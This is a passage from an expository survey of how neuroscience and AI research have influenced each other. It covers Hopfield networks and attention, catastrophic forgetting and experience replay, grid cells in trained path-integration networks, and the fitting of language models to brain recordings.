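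In Hopfield's simulations, a network could store up to about 0.15 patterns per unit. In 1985 Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated the limit as 0.138 for large networks, so 1,000 units can hold about 138 random patterns. Beyond the limit, the network loses all its memories at once, not only the latest ones. Even below it, the network can settle into a blend of several stored patterns instead of one of them. *The recent Physics and Chemistry Nobel Prizes, AI, and the convergence* compares such errors to the hallucinations of language models.

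### From magnets to the hippocampus

The energy formula came from physics. It has the same form as the energy in the Ising model, a standard model of magnets in which each atom points up or down and the energy is lower when neighbouring atoms match. In materials called spin glasses, some pairs of neighbours have lower energy when they match and others when they differ, which creates many stable arrangements. Hopfield saw that a network could use each stable arrangement as a memory.

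Hopfield's network took its units and learning rule from biology. *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics* notes that he used the threshold neurons of McCulloch and Pitts and set the weights by Hebb's rule. It also describes the brain's connections as mostly symmetric, which overstates their symmetry. Hopfield's proof requires equal weights in both directions between each pair of units, which raises the same biological difficulty as the copied weights in backpropagation.

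Hopfield shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped extend Hopfield's network into the Boltzmann machine. The Boltzmann machine uses statistical physics to learn from examples.

Neuroscientists used Hopfield's model to explain the hippocampus, a curled structure deep in the brain that people need to form new memories of events. David Marr had proposed in 1971 that the hippocampus can complete a memory from a fragment. Hopfield's network gave theorists a precise way to describe this process, especially in CA3, a region of the hippocampus whose neurons connect heavily to one another. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, describe recall as settling into an attractor, a stable pattern that similar or incomplete patterns converge towards.

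In 2002 Kazu Nakazawa, Susumu Tonegawa and colleagues tested the idea in mice that lacked, only in CA3, a receptor used to strengthen synapses. These mice could find a hidden platform in a pool when the usual landmarks were all visible. When the researchers removed most of the landmarks, the mice did badly, while normal mice still managed. This is the behavior expected of an animal that can store memories but can't complete them from fragments. According to *Hopfield Networks as Models of Emergent Function in Biology*, theorists also use Hopfield networks to study how the hippocampus represents places.

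### The same formula as attention

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, use an operation called attention. For each position in a text, the network computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a list called a key from every position. It multiplies corresponding numbers in the two lists and adds up the products to get a score. The softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1, and the position receives a blend of information, called values, in those shares.

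In 2020 Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed that a newer kind of Hopfield network has the same update rule. Its units can take any value, and in each step the network compares its state with every stored pattern:

new state = the sum of (share × stored pattern), where the shares are softmax(β × similarity)

The number β controls how strongly the best match dominates. Suppose the network stores (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, −1, 1), and starts from (1, 1, −1, 0), with the last value missing. The similarities are 3 and 1. With β at 1, the shares are 0.88 and 0.12, and the new state is about (1, 0.76, −1, −0.76). The missing value now has the correct sign, and a larger β would bring it closer to −1. This update is the attention formula, with the stored patterns as both keys and values. Such a network can store far more than 0.138 patterns per unit, because its capacity grows exponentially with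 the number of units.

Researchers noticed the resemblance only after engineers had built transformers. The 2017 paper that introduced them does not cite Hopfield, and attention had developed from work on machine translation. Hassabis and colleagues credit Hopfield with bringing content-addressable retrieval from neuroscience into AI. That may be fair for the general concept, but he didn't supply the formula that transformers use. The match lets theorists analyse attention as a form of memory.

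It is weaker evidence that brains use attention of this kind. The Transmitter's *The brain holds no exclusive rights on how to create intelligence* points out that neurons mostly combine activity with synaptic weights, whereas attention multiplies one set of activity by another, which would be awkward for neurons. This difficulty would disappear if the keys were memories stored in synapses, but a transformer computes its keys afresh from the input text.

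### Why new learning can erase old learning

A Hopfield network fails when it stores too many patterns, but networks that learn by backpropagation can lose old skills even when they have spare capacity, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting.

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated catastrophic forgetting in 1989 with a test that psychologists use on people. A volunteer learns a list of word pairs, such as locomotive–dishtowel, and then a second list that pairs the same first words with new partners, such as locomotive–banana. People forget some of the first list but still recall more than half of it after mastering the second. McCloskey and Cohen's network lost virtually all of the first list before it got a single answer right on the second. Both lists depended on the same weights, and nothing in the second round of training kept those weights near the values the first list needed.

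McClelland and colleagues used this failure to explain why the brain seems to store memories twice, and so slowly the second time. In the 1950s surgeons removed much of the hippocampus and nearby tissue from a patient known as H.M. to treat his epilepsy. He could no longer form new memories of events, and he lost those from the weeks and months before the operation, but older memories survived. When researchers damaged rats' hippocampal systems within a day of an experience, the rats performed at chance when tested later, but rats damaged after a longer delay did much better. Memories therefore seem to depend on the hippocampus at first and gradually become independent of it, which may take 15 years or more in some people.

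The researchers trained a network on facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin can fly. Through many small changes to its weights, it learned to separate plants from animals, and later birds from fish. Then they taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but not fly. When they presented only the penguin facts repeatedly, the network learned them quickly but began to attribute the same abilities to other animals and, to a lesser extent, plants. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, it learned more slowly but forgot almost nothing.

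According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the cortex has to learn slowly from a mixture of experiences to find the structure they share. The hippocampus stores each event quickly in a sparse code, in which few neurons are active and similar events overlap little. It then replays recent events so that the cortex can mix them with everything else. McClelland, in *Memory as a Constructive Process*, says that the theory grew out of the neural network research of the 1980s and that not everyone accepts it. A weakness of machine learning networks gave neuroscientists an explanation for why the brain divides its memory this way.

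Brains may have this problem too. McClelland and colleagues report an unpublished finding by the neuroscientist Michael Merzenich that very repetitive hand tasks can make neurons in the sensory cortex lose their distinct responses. This leads to a loss of motor control called focal dystonia, which practising a mixture of exercises can correct.

### Replay in rats and in programs

The theory depends on the hippocampus reinstating old events, and Marr had suggested in 1971 that this happens during sleep. In 1989 Constantine Pavlides and Jonathan Winson found that hippocampal neurons that had been active while a rat was awake were also more active in its later sleep. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton, who co-developed the 1995 theory, recorded 50 to 100 neurons at once. Cells that had fired together while a rat explored tended to fire together again when it later slept or rested in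 a different place. This pattern was absent from sleep before the exploration.

By then, engineers had a technique called experience replay. Long-Ji Lin, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, presented it in a 1991 conference paper, *Self-Improvement Based on Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching*, and in more detail in *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (1992). Lin's programs controlled a simulated creature that looked for food and avoided four enemies on a 25-by-25 grid. Ordinary temporal-difference learning used each experience once and discarded it, which Lin considered wasteful because some experiences are rare and others, such as being caught, are harmful. The program therefore kept its 100 most recent games and replayed a few after each new one. This sped up learning, and worked better than having the program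 learn to predict the effects of its actions and practise on the predictions.

McClelland worked at the same university as Lin, who cited his 1986 work on how networks represent information but nothing about the hippocampus or sleep. Neuroscientists had the idea of replay first, but Lin appears to have reached it independently.

Lin also found that replay works better backwards. Suppose a program takes five steps to reach food, and all its value estimates start at 0. If it replays the steps in order, only the last step gains value on the first pass, and the first step gains none until the fifth. If it replays them in reverse, all five gain value in one pass. In 2006 David Foster and Matthew Wilson discovered that when a rat pauses after running along a track, its hippocampus replays the route in reverse. In 2018 Marcelo Mattar and Nathaniel Daw used reinforcement learning theory from machine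 learning to predict which memories an animal should replay, and when replay should run forwards or backwards.

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind, 2013) made experience replay famous. The program stored its last million frames and trained on 32 randomly chosen moments at a time. Mnih and colleagues gave three engineering reasons for this. Each moment could contribute to many weight changes. Learning from successive frames in order is inefficient because they are so alike. A program that learns only from its current behaviour can also get stuck, for example when moving left produces training data mostly from the left of the screen. The program beat all earlier learning methods on six of seven games and a human expert on three. They credited replay to Lin, and none of the paper's 26 references is to neuroscience.

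The biological explanation first appeared in the 2015 Nature version of the work, whose authors included Demis Hassabis and Dharshan Kumaran, who had both studied the hippocampus. Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions* called replay "neurobiologically inspired", and Hassabis and colleagues later wrote that theories of memory "directly inspired" it. Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland (2016) updated complementary learning systems theory, and Research & Development World quoted Kumaran as saying that the theory had inspired parts of the Atari player.

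Both accounts can be partly right. Hassabis had written his doctoral thesis on the hippocampus before he co-founded DeepMind, and his interest in memory may have made the company more willing to try replay. But replay had been named and shown to work in a neural network two decades earlier, and the 2013 paper gives sufficient reasons for using it without mentioning the brain. The biological justification was recorded after the choice was made, and the only evidence that biology prompted the choice is later recollection.

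The borrowing was also loose. The 2013 program stored raw experience and sampled it at random, while the hippocampus is thought to store a compressed sketch of an event. *Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) replaced random sampling with a ranking and beat the original method on 41 of 49 games. Hassabis and colleagues compare this to how the hippocampus favours highly rewarding events, but the 2015 program ranked moments by the size of their prediction errors. Mnih and colleagues had already suggested such a ranking in 2013, citing a method from machine learning.

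### Protecting the weights that matter

Replay prevents forgetting by keeping the old data, while another approach keeps the old weights from changing. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses strengthen, and the small swellings that carry them grow. Hassabis and colleagues describe experiments in which many of these changes lasted for months, even while the mouse learned other things. When researchers used light to reverse the changes, the mouse lost the skill. Stefano Fusi and colleagues had proposed in 2005 that synapses can move through a series of states, each harder to change than the last.

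In 2017 James Kirkpatrick and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, cited this work when they introduced elastic weight consolidation. After a network has learned task A, it learns task B by minimising

loss = loss on task B + the sum over all weights of (λ/2) × F × (weight − old weight)²

F measures how much task A depends on a weight. It is large if a small change to the weight would greatly alter the network's answers on task A. λ sets how much task A matters compared with the new task. The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back toward its old value, and F sets the spring's stiffness.

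Suppose two weights are both 0.5 after task A, with an F of 10 for the first and 0.1 for the second, and λ is 1. Task B needs them to add up to 2, and its loss is the square of the shortfall. Without the penalty, both weights rise to 1. With the penalty, the first rises only to 0.51, while the second rises to 1.44. They add up to 1.95, so task B is nearly solved. Measured by the penalty, the damage to task A falls from 1.26 to 0.04.

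Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested elastic weight consolidation on handwritten digits, making each new task by shuffling the pixels in a different way. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Protecting all weights equally preserved the first task but left too little freedom to learn the others. Only elastic weight consolidation kept the earlier tasks while learning new ones. They then trained one network on ten Atari games in turn. With ordinary training, its total score never exceeded the equivalent of playing a single game at human level. With elastic weight consolidation, it learned to play several, though it did worse than ten separate networks, each trained on one game.

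This is one of the better-documented cases of inspiration, because the researchers cited particular experiments at the time and compared networks with and without the borrowed feature. The experiments they cited suggested that some connections should become harder to change, but not how to choose them. The researchers took the formula for choosing them from Bayesian statistics, using what the network learned from task A as prior knowledge for task B.

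Elastic weight consolidation can fail when a network must choose among everything it has learned. In 2019 Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias taught networks to recognise the ten digits two at a time, then gave them the harder and more realistic test of choosing among all ten. Networks trained with elastic weight consolidation got about 20% right, which is what a network would score if it knew only the last pair. Networks that replayed imitations of earlier digits, generated by a second network, got more than 90%.

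### How current systems keep learning

Etter wrote in November 2025 that standard deep networks still struggle to build up knowledge step by step. Most chatbots avoid the problem by keeping their weights fixed after release. New information goes into their input instead, as conversation text, documents found by a search, or notes the model has saved to a file. This resembles a hippocampus attached to a cortex that has stopped learning. Google researchers introduced an approach called Nested Learning in November 2025 and compared language models to people with anterograde amnesia, the condition that left H.M. unable to form new memories. They proposed networks whose parts learn at different speeds.

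Companies do change the weights when they train a new version, and mixing in old data remains a standard defence against forgetting. Selective protection has also returned in a new form. In October 2025 Jessy Lin and colleagues, at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, gave a language model a large bank of memory slots and taught it new facts by changing only the slots it used much more for those facts than for ordinary text. The model's score on a set of general-knowledge questions fell by 89% after ordinary training on the new facts and by 11% with the selective method, and it learned the facts equally well both ways.

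Some products now learn almost continuously. In September 2025 the makers of the coding tool Cursor described using reinforcement learning to train the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. They collect users' reactions to the suggestions and can release an updated model within about two hours. But the model has one narrow job, so it runs less risk of losing unrelated skills than a general chatbot.

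Other researchers are trying to move knowledge from the input into the weights. In January 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues described a method in which one copy of a language model sees a worked example in its input, and a second copy learns to respond the same way without seeing the example. This disturbs old skills less than ordinary training on the examples, because it starts from answers the model would already give. The copy that sees the example acts much like the hippocampus in the 1995 theory, holding new information temporarily and teaching it to a slower learner.

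## Grid cells in trained networks

The hippocampus also helps an animal know where it is. In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky found neurons there, now called place cells, that fire mainly when a rat is in one spot. In 2005 the laboratory of May-Britt and Edvard Moser in Norway described grid cells in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus. Each grid cell fires at many points across a floor, and these points form a lattice of equilateral triangles. The lattice is usually called hexagonal because each point has six nearest neighbours. O'Keefe and the Mosers shared a Nobel Prize in 2014.

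A grid cell fires when a rat is at any of a set of points that form a regular triangular grid. Nothing in the rat's surroundings has this pattern, so theorists wanted to know why the brain produces it. From 2018, several groups reported that artificial networks developed similar grids when trained to keep track of position. Critics replied that the grids resulted from the modellers' design choices. This is the best-documented case in which a network model is said to have misled brain research.

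### Keeping track of position

A person who walks 3 metres east and then 4 metres north in the dark can work out that the starting point is 5 metres away. Estimating position by adding up one's own movements is called path integration.

Grid cells come in groups called modules. The cells in a module share the same spacing and orientation, but their lattices are shifted relative to one another, so together they cover the floor. A rodent has a handful of modules, and the spacing increases by a factor of very roughly 1.4 from one module to the next.

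Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells Are the Answer, What Is the Question*, explain why this arrangement suits path integration. Suppose a corridor is marked off in steps, and one module has three cells, numbered 0 to 2, that repeat every three steps, while another has four cells, numbered 0 to 3, that repeat every four. At step 7, cell 1 of the small module and cell 3 of the large one are active. At step 8, cells 2 and 0 are active. These seven cells can label 12 positions, and adding a third module of five cells raises that to 60 positions with 12 cells. Place cells that each fire at one spot would need 60 cells to do the same. Place cells that fire at several scattered spots could also label many positions, but the brain would have to learn separately which combination follows which. In a grid module, the active cell and the movement always determine the next cell.

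Theorists had already built path integrators by hand. In a continuous attractor model, neurons sit on an imaginary sheet, excite their near neighbours and inhibit those further away. Activity settles into a regular array of bumps, and movement signals shift the array across the sheet. Such a model shows how a circuit could produce grids, but it can't explain why brains have them, because the modeller chooses the wiring to get them. Training seemed to avoid this limitation. If a network trained only to track position developed grids anyway, that would suggest they are a natural solution to the problem.

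### Networks that developed grids

Cueva and Wei (2018), in *Emergence of Grid-Like Representations by Training Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained a recurrent network of 100 units to track a simulated animal's position. At each of 500 time steps, the network received the animal's speed and direction and had to output its x and y coordinates. Some units learned to fire at locations that formed a regular lattice. Others fired along walls, as the brain's border cells do. These border-like units appeared earlier in training than the grid-like ones; similarly, border cells mature before grid cells in young rats.

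The grids appeared only when Cueva and Wei added noise, set the speed to zero for much of the time so that the network had to hold its position in memory, and penalised high activity. In square arenas the lattices were rectangular instead of hexagonal, and they did not come in a range of spacings. Cueva and Wei listed the missing spacings as a limitation, but concluded that grid cells may be a natural way to represent space efficiently in a brain with many recurrent connections.

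In the same year, Andrea Banino and colleagues, mostly at DeepMind, published a larger study in Nature. Their network represented position through simulated place cells, each with a smooth bump of activity around its own location. Grid-like patterns appeared in a layer trained with 50% dropout. The team wrote that such patterns "emerge in a generic network trained to path integrate", and used the network in a program that navigated virtual mazes.

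Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2023), in *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, found that the units in the DeepMind network were no more grid-like than smoothed random noise and usually froze when the simulated animal walked past the edge of its training arena. They fixed both problems with a simpler recurrent network. Forbidding negative activity produced clean hexagonal grids, and a small penalty on large weights let the network keep tracking position beyond the arena. The network's stable activity patterns lay roughly on a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface, as they do in hand-built models and in recordings of real grid cells. They concluded that their work linked path integration to hexagonal grids.

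### Eleven thousand networks

Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete then tested how often a network that learns path integration also develops grids. Fiete had co-developed a leading hand-built model of grid cells in 2009. For *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), the three trained more than 11,000 networks in a simulated arena 2.2 metres square, varying the design, the training method and the format of the network's position output.

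"No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience" (2022) reports that most of the networks in the study learned to track position to within 10 centimetres, but few developed anything like grid cells. This was despite a lenient test, which recorded a network as possibly having grid cells if a single unit scored above a threshold, and a search mostly around settings that had produced grid cells before.

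Whether grids formed depended on the training target, the output that the network learned to produce. In this set-up, no grids developed in networks trained to report x and y coordinates, to report angle and distance, or to drive place cells whose activity forms a simple bump. Lattices appeared reliably only with a target called a difference of softmaxes. With this target, each simulated place cell is most active at its own spot, drops below its resting level in a ring around it, and returns to rest further out, a profile shaped like a Mexican hat. Earlier publications had described a slightly different hat, made from two bell curves of equal height, but their code used the softmax version. Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the target as described, and no grids formed. They also searched closely among other Mexican-hat targets that should in theory produce grids. Only one run in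 1,086 did better than the softmax target usually did, and two more runs with the same settings but different random starting points failed.

Nearly every network that formed grids had a single module. The width of the hat-shaped place-cell target determined the grid spacing, so the networks could not predict the spacings seen in animals. Real place cells also differ from the target. They have no inhibitory ring, their fields vary in width, and many fire in several places. With simulated place cells that had varied widths and several fields each, the networks tracked position just as accurately but no longer formed grids.

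### Why the target contains the grid

The mathematics that explains this comes largely from the other side of the dispute. Sorscher, Mel and colleagues published a first version of their theory in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), four years before the Neuron paper.

Any pattern of activity over a floor can be written as a sum of waves with different lengths and directions. A network that has to reproduce a target with limited means does best by copying the strongest waves in it. For a simple bump, the strongest component is a constant level with no wave at all. The softmax hat is a narrow bump minus a wide one, each scaled so that its values add up to 1, and the two constants cancel. If the wide bump is twice as wide as the narrow one, the strength of a wave of length L is

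strength = exp(−2π²σ²/L²) − exp(−8π²σ²/L²)

where σ is the width of the narrow bump. With σ at 12 centimetres, a value that gave good grids, a 3-metre wave has a strength of 0.09, a 78-centimetre wave 0.47 and a 30-centimetre wave 0.04. The target therefore favours waves about 78 centimetres long, whatever the network does with its movement signals.

Waves of that length running in any direction reproduce the target equally well. Two equal waves at right angles add up to a square lattice that ranges from −2 to +2. Three equal waves at 60 degrees to one another add up to a hexagonal lattice that reaches +3 where the crests meet and never falls below −1.5. The ban on negative activity favours the hexagonal pattern because it falls less far below zero.

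In open space, three 78-centimetre waves combine into a grid with a spacing of about 90 centimetres. A hat-shaped target 16 centimetres wide would give a spacing of about 121 centimetres. The modeller therefore sets the grid spacing by choosing the target's width, and a target with one favoured wavelength tends to produce one grid module.

This argument does not depend on path integration. Sorscher and colleagues showed this themselves by obtaining hexagonal grids from a network that received place-cell activity but no movement signal.

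### The replies

Sorscher and colleagues replied in November 2022. According to their critics, they took the criticism as an accusation of hidden fine-tuning and argued that the theory already explained the failures. They also presented new code in which simple bumps produced lattices, and simulations in which grids persisted when the width of the Mexican hat changed.

In *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) answered that they objected to a target that nobody would choose unless they wanted grids, and to papers that presented the grids as a result of path integration, and had never objected to fine-tuning. They found that the new code used a more complicated network, like DeepMind's, with 50% dropout. With little or no dropout, the lattices disappeared but the network tracked position as well as before. The reply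 covered widths from 11 to 13 centimetres, but between 8 and 20 centimetres the grids appeared at some widths and not at others. Non-negative networks formed hexagonal lattices but also square ones, which the theory had not predicted.

The complaint about presentation is mostly fair. The Neuron paper's highlights attribute hexagonal grids to path integration and non-negative firing without mentioning the hat. But the short summary on its first page says that "center-surround outputs" (the hat) are essential, and the results section explains why.

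Real place cells do not seem to have the properties required by the unified theory of the origin of grid cells. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023) checked two of these properties in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*. The theory needs place cells to cover the floor evenly, so that the similarity between the activity at two points depends only on the distance and direction between them. In 320 recording sessions, the real cells departed significantly from simulated cells that met this condition. That alone is weak evidence, since any real population will differ from an ideal one. But the theory also needs the dominant patterns in the activity to be periodic, and in the real data they were not.

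The theory also depends on the hat shape, but place cells' spikes do not show it, and the team found no sign of it in published recordings of the voltage inside place cells. Defenders have suggested that the hat might describe only the part of a place cell's input that comes from grid cells. The critics know of no experiment that could test this.

### Which goals produce the brain's grid

Dorrell and Whittington reviewed the literature after several years of these exchanges and partly agreed with each side. They don't consider the narrow range of settings a decisive objection, because the brain could use those settings. They consider the missing hat shape a more serious problem. But they think path integration belongs in the explanation, because of how cells line up within a module.

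Theories that require only a good code for position can produce hexagonal cells, but their lattices fall into two groups rotated 30 degrees from each other. Recorded cells don't show this pattern. Aligning the lattices doesn't make the code more efficient, because two cells with parallel lattices fail to distinguish the same pairs of places. Alignment is useful if the network also has to update the code from movement (path integration), and models that add this requirement produce aligned cells. The 2022 critique left open what path integration contributes if it can't produce grids by itself, and in these models it aligns them.

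To produce several modules, a network also needs a training objective that gives little reward for separating places that are already easy to tell apart. Many models instead reward the network for making the activity at different places as different as possible, however distinct the places already are. Dorrell and colleagues proposed a score that measures the confusion between two places as exp(−d²/2), where d is the difference in activity relative to the noise. Raising d from 0.5 to 1 cuts the confusion by 0.28, but raising it from 3 to 3.5 cuts it by less than 0.01. Training therefore concentrates on the places the network still confuses, which favours combinations of cells over single ones.

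The review compares the best codes under each set of goals when neurons are scarce and activity can't be negative:

| How the model scores the code | Position code only | Code must also update from movement |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rewarding differences between places | Place cells with one field each | One module of grid cells |
| Stops once places are easy to tell apart | Place cells with several scattered fields | Several modules of grid cells |

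When neurons are plentiful, ordinary place cells do better than grid cells in every case. Grids therefore need a precise code for position, a way to update it from movement, and biological limits such as scarce neurons and non-negative firing. The evidence that several modules can emerge is still limited. Dorrell and Whittington know of only two models that produce several modules without having them built in, and both use the score that Dorrell's team proposed. One is by Schaeffer, Khona, Fiete and colleagues, who in 2023 replaced the place-cell target with direct requirements for the code.

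No model yet reproduces every feature of the brain's grid system. Some entorhinal neurons fire on a grid only when the animal faces a certain direction. In hand-built models, these cells shift the grid pattern as the animal moves, and estimates of real connections match the wiring this requires. The models that produce several modules have no such cells, because movement changes the models' weights directly. In ordinary recurrent networks, Vemund Schøyen and colleagues found that cells firing in parallel bands do the path integration, and that the network can track position without its grid cells. If that is right, the grids in those networks are a by-product of the training target, while grid cells in the brain seem to help track position.

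The link between real grid cells and path integration is also less certain than Dorrell and Whittington first claimed in their review. In the best experiment, removing a receptor from mice disrupted their grid cells but spared other spatial cells, and the mice became worse at path integration. Dorrell and Whittington called the behavioural evidence "specific and strong". Peer reviewers at eLife objected that experimenters can hardly isolate path integration in rodents, and Dorrell and Whittington agreed that they had overstated the case.

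### Would the model have predicted the cells?

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete proposed a demanding standard for such models, which is whether they would have led anyone to predict grid cells before the cells were discovered. They thought it highly improbable that networks trained on path integration would have done so.

For a modeller in 2004 who knew about place cells but not grid cells, the obvious training targets would have been coordinates or simple bumps. In most settings, networks trained on those targets would have tracked position well without forming grids. Even if the modeller had tried the softmax hat, the networks with grids would not have seemed better, because the hat does not improve path integration. A modeller who already knows about grid cells can keep adjusting the setup until grids appear.

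Older theories did better on this test. Before anyone had seen a grid cell, Alexei Samsonovich and Bruce McNaughton proposed a path integrator that represented space periodically, which implied that cells would fire on a lattice, though a square one. Hand-built attractor models came after the discovery and were designed to produce grids, but they also implied that two grid cells with overlapping lattices should keep firing together in new environments and during sleep. Experimenters later confirmed this.

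The standard allows explanations of known facts, which can be strong evidence if the modeller had independent reasons for every ingredient. In the reviewers' exchange, one argued that a modeller who adjusts the settings until grids appear can't then use the grids as evidence of what the cells are for. Dorrell and Whittington replied that nearly every theory has settings, and that modellers should report which ones work and keep the theory while it remains useful. That is reasonable for a theory that goes on to predict something new, but it gives little support to one that has only reproduced a pattern already contained in its target. The same question arises for the 2023 model by Schaeffer, Khona, Fiete and colleagues, who also knew about grid cells when they chose its goals.

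A high score for brain predictivity would not have revealed the problem. In 2021 Aran Nayebi and colleagues, including Sorscher, reported that networks trained on the softmax hat explained almost as much of the activity in a mouse's entorhinal cortex as activity from other mice did. Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete suspected that networks with more varied activity scored higher simply because varied activity makes it easier to fit the linear map behind the score. Across the designs they checked, networks with more varied activity had higher scores, and two other groups found the same pattern in monkey vision and human hearing.

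Theories of grid cells can be tested in three dimensions as well as two, and nearly all of them imply that firing fields in three-dimensional space form a regular, densely packed lattice. In 2021 two teams, one recording from flying bats and the other from climbing rats, found no such lattice, only firing fields scattered through the space. Dorrell and Whittington point to 2026 work suggesting that the scattered fields are actually a series of ordinary flat grids. That would reconcile the theories with the recordings, but only by adding an assumption after the recordings were made.

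## Language models as models of the brain's language areas

Neuroscientists can record grid cells in rats and bats, but they can study human language only in people. Until about 2020 they did this mostly with brain scanners, which track blood flow and so blur together several seconds of activity, and with occasional recordings from patients who had electrodes in or on their brains for medical reasons. These methods located the brain's language areas, a network in the frontal and temporal lobes, mostly on the left, that responds strongly to sentences, whether heard or read, and much less to strings of made-up words. It was much less clear what those areas compute.

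Theorists also had few mechanisms to test. Linguists described language with symbols and rules, but nobody could use these to calculate how active a patch of cortex should be during a given sentence. The simplest models that allowed such calculations were n-gram models, which use word counts to estimate the probability of each word from the few words before it. A word's surprisal is −log₂ of that probability, so a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 and one with a probability of 1 in 100 has a surprisal of 6.6. The review *Linguistics and human brain* reports that surprisal predicted the N400, an electrical response about 400 milliseconds after an unexpected word.

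Transformers gave researchers numerical representations of words that change with context. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers called an embedding, and words used in similar contexts get similar lists. Older methods such as GloVe give each word one fixed list, so "bank" has the same numbers in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. A transformer recalculates the list at every layer using the preceding words, so the numbers for "bank" can differ between those sentences. It can do this for any text, and engineers can train it without labelled examples by having it predict the next word. Most comparisons with the brain have used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

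### Fitting a language model to a brain scan

In the most widely used set of recordings, ten volunteers read short passages in a scanner, one sentence at a time. Each sentence stayed on the screen for four seconds, followed by a four-second gap. The passages contained 627 sentences over two experiments. The scanner divides the brain into small blocks called voxels, and the researchers reduced the recording to one number per voxel for each sentence.

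They then run the same passages through a model such as GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers and 1.5 billion weights, and take a list of 1,600 numbers for each sentence from one of the layers. They score the model as vision researchers score image networks, by fitting a linear map for each voxel, testing it on held-back sentences and correcting for the noise ceiling, and they report the layer that does best. They need held-back sentences because each map has 1,600 weights, more than there are sentences, and could match the voxel's response to every sentence used in the fitting even if the numbers were meaningless.

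The ceiling for these scans is 0.32, compared with 0.82 for the monkey recordings used in vision research. The predictions of a model with a perfect score therefore have a correlation of 0.32 with the scans and explain about a tenth of their variance.

### Evidence that the brain predicts the next word

Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues (2021), in *The neural architecture of language*, ran this procedure on 43 models. Besides the passages, they used recordings from electrodes on the brains of five people reading 52 sentences, and scans of five people listening to eight stories. GPT2-XL did best overall, reaching close to 100% of the ceiling on the passages and the sentences, and 32% on the stories.

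Schrimpf and his co-authors found that models better at predicting the next word in Wikipedia articles also had higher brain scores, with an average correlation of 0.44. Performance on other language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, did not correlate with brain scores. They concluded that the brain's language system, like GPT-2, is optimised to predict what comes next. An untrained GPT2-XL with random weights still reached about 51% of the ceiling on average, which they took as a sign that the transformer design itself has something in common with the brain.

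The 43 models came from different laboratories and differed in many ways. Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, had more control because they trained 36 transformers themselves and scored each at 100 points during training. Their 102 volunteers read 400 Dutch sentences, once in a scanner and once under magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond. The better a network was at guessing words from context, the better it predicted brain responses, with a correlation of 0.57 for the scans and 0.77 for MEG.

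The scores were tiny because the recordings were noisy. A typical network reached 0.048 for the scans, compared with an estimated ceiling of 0.060. For MEG it reached 0.041, about twice the estimated ceiling of 0.020, so that estimate was clearly too low.

More direct evidence came from nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on their brains, who listened to a 30-minute podcast. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) first asked 50 other people to guess each of the story's 5,113 words from the ten words before it. The average person got 28% right, compared with 6% for always guessing "the". The group's most common guess was right for about 37% of the words and GPT-2's top guess for 36%, and the two often agreed.

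The team fitted a map from each word's embedding to the patients' brain activity at each electrode, at many moments before and after the word began. At 160 electrodes that responded reliably to words, the map predicted activity better than chance as early as 800 milliseconds before the word began. When GPT-2 guessed the wrong word, activity beforehand matched the guess, and activity afterward matched the word actually spoken. For instance, GPT-2 expected "ocean" after "our story begins deep in the", but the speaker said "rainforest". Goldstein's team concluded that listeners constantly predict the next word without being asked to.

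### Shuffled sentences, position and word count

The strongest criticism concerns how researchers choose which sentences to hold back for testing. Schrimpf's team shuffled all the sentences before splitting them, so a test sentence often came from the same passage as sentences used in the fitting. Brain activity changes slowly, and neighbouring recordings resemble each other for reasons that may have nothing to do with language. Suppose a voxel's responses to three sentences in a passage are 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. About 1.1 is a good guess for its response to the held-back fourth sentence, even without reading the passage.

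Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024), in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?*, built a model that only gives each passage its own label and neighbouring sentences similar numbers. When the researchers divided shuffled sentences between fitting and testing, this model predicted the passage scans better than GPT2-XL did. When they held back whole passages for testing, it scored zero because the labels of those passages had never appeared in the fitting. GPT2-XL still predicted something, but its middle layers now did best, whereas its early and late layers had done best with shuffled sentences.

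The same group extended the analysis to 45 models in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* (Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues, *Nature Communications*, 2026). When they held back whole passages, sentences or stories for testing, the link between next-word prediction and brain score was no longer significant among models that use context. It appeared only if they included models such as GloVe, which give each word one fixed representation and do badly at both. The advantage of models that read in one direction, such as GPT-2, depended partly on how the researchers represented each sentence. For the passages, Schrimpf's team had used the model's activations at the sentence's last word or punctuation mark. With this method, 51% of comparisons significantly favoured one-directional transformers over those that read in both directions, but fewer than 10% did when the activations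 were averaged or summed over the whole sentence.

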